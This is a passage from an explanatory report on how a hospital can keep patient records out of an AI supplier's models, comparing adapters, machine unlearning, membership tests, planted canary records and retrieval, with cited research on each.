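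To test the separation, the researchers compared a model's behaviour with the right adapter and with the wrong one. They measured how well a membership test could tell the two apart, and how much better the model answered questions about the domain. By both measures, the adapters gave authorised users an advantage over others on five public datasets, including medical questions and news stories. The datasets were stand-ins for company records, and the tests don't show how well the design would work with thousands of staff whose permissions change every week.

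Users with access to several domains complicate the design. The system can merge the adapters, which may blur what each one learned, or the organisation can train a separate adapter for every combination of domains. Ten domains would require 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 adapters.

Domains are also too broad to limit access to the patient in the referral. A cardiologist is allowed to use the cardiology adapter, but it may have memorised details of patients the cardiologist has never treated. The hospital could instead train an adapter on each patient's file, but each one would be an unreliable copy of records that the hospital can already look up. Storage would be affordable, since at an illustrative 40 megabytes each, adapters for the 124,000 patients in the Michigan study would need about 5 terabytes.

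A cheaper alternative is to train a single model to answer sensitive questions only when the user supplies a secret key. This gives much weaker protection, because the model contains the information whether or not the user has the key, and a clever prompt or further training might reveal it.

### How completely unlearning works

When a developer hasn't separated the data in advance, it can retrain the whole model without the withdrawn letters, delete the model or try unlearning. Regulators have occasionally chosen deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete models it had developed with users' photos. Unlearning is meant to avoid such losses by adjusting the finished model. A simple version changes the parameters to reduce

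L(keep) − λL(forget)

L measures how badly the model predicts a set of texts, and λ sets how much weight forgetting gets. The adjustment makes the model worse at predicting the withdrawn letters and is meant to keep it good at everything else.

Ideally, the model would behave as if the letters had never been in its training data. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests for this using 200 invented authors, so that no model could have learned about them beforehand. The researchers trained models on questions and answers about all the authors, tried to remove what the models had learned about some of them, and compared the results with models that had never been trained on those authors. None of the methods they tested matched those models closely enough to count as effective.

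*MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods for making models forget training data, using news articles and Harry Potter books. Most stopped the models from reciting the text, but only one avoided serious privacy leaks. One reason is that a method can make a model predict a withdrawn letter far worse than any other letter, which reveals that the letter was once in its training data. The methods also damaged the models' general performance and worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as patients' withdrawals would.

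Information that a model appears to have forgotten often comes back. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded models' parameters to four bits, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general performance, the models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding erased most of the change. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy on those other facts, so the information must still have been in their parameters.

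Researchers have since proposed sturdier methods, but the EDPB still says in its July 2026 guidelines that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. Unlearning may help make an accidental leak less likely, but a hospital shouldn't accept it as proof of deletion, particularly if the supplier gives customers the model's parameters, which they can round or retrain.

### Testing whether a model was trained on a letter

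If the hospital refuses the supplier's request, it may later want to check whether the supplier respected the refusal. It can use a membership test, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the letter, since models tend to predict their training data better than new text. To run it, the hospital needs the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which many commercial services don't disclose.

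These tests are unreliable for a single document. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) evaluated several of them on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and in most settings they barely beat guessing. Models see so much text, and each document so few times, that one document has little effect on the model. A stronger test compares the model with reference models that the tester has trained with and without the document. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used this test, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings (guessing scores 0.5). Few hospitals could afford to train the reference models this test requires.

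Some earlier tests had looked much better because of a flaw in their design, which compared documents from the training data with newer ones written after it was collected. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that one can often do better by looking only at the documents, without using the model. For example, a letter that mentions a drug approved last month can't have been in last year's training data.

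Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an accuser can't usually work out how often a test would wrongly accuse an innocent developer. They recommend planting random text instead. Before releasing any letters, the hospital could invent a patient and choose a reference number at random from 1,000 candidates. If it later suspects the supplier, it ranks all 1,000 by how well the model predicts each one. For a model that never saw the file, every rank is equally likely, so the chance that the real number would rank *r* or better is

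p = *r* / 1,000

If the real number ranks first, the chance of a false accusation is 1 in 1,000. If the numbers for three independent invented patients all rank first, the chance falls to 1 in a billion. A middling rank proves nothing, because the model may have been trained on the number once without memorising it. Planting many copies may not help, because developers remove duplicates from their data, which the EDPB recommends to limit memorisation.

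The hospital could also test the whole collection. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that combines many weak tests over many documents and compares the suspect documents with similar ones that the developer can't have used. The method correctly identified which parts of a large public collection a model had been trained on, with no false positives. It needs a fair comparison group, which the hospital can easily create by setting aside a few hundred random letters before it releases the rest to anyone. The test would then have a good chance of showing that the supplier had used the collection, but not that it had used this patient's letter.

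### Leaving the records in the database

With retrieval, the developer doesn't train on patients' records at all. When the agent needs a fact, it fetches the document from the database and the model reads it for that one task. The purpose check can then do what it was designed to do:

| | Training on a record | Retrieving it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose check | Once, before training | Every time an agent requests the record |
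| Log | A program read the record for training | Which task used the record, and for whom |
| Withdrawal | Retrain, remove a part or try unlearning | Block or delete the record, and later tasks can't read it |
| Who may learn its contents | Potentially anyone who uses the model | Users whose requests the database allows |

In some tests, retrieving data instead of training on it reduces accuracy only a little. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with riskier material kept in a separate store that the model searches as it generates text. The owner can delete a document from the store at any time. The test domains included clinical notes. On text unlike the model's training data, adding the store closed 90% of the performance gap with a model trained on a much broader collection. The model had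 only 1.3 billion parameters, so the gap could be different for today's models.

The search index needs the same protection as the records. Many retrieval systems turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, to find passages with similar meanings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) reports recovering 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. If a patient withdraws a letter, the hospital has to delete the letter's embeddings too.

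Retrieval can also turn into training without anyone deciding it should. Each time the referral agent fetches a document, the text goes into the model's prompt, and an outside supplier may store the prompt and use it to train its next model. An earlier Council draft would have barred developers from applying the proposed sensitive-data exception to data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The hospital should act before the law settles this. Its contract can forbid the supplier to train on prompts, and it can include its invented patients in a few prompts to check that the supplier complies.

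Some skills are hard to supply through retrieval, such as judging which details a heart specialist needs. The supplier could teach the agent these skills by training it on invented letters, or on real ones from patients who have agreed. The agent would still look up this patient's diagnosis, medicines and allergies in the database when the doctor asks for the letter.
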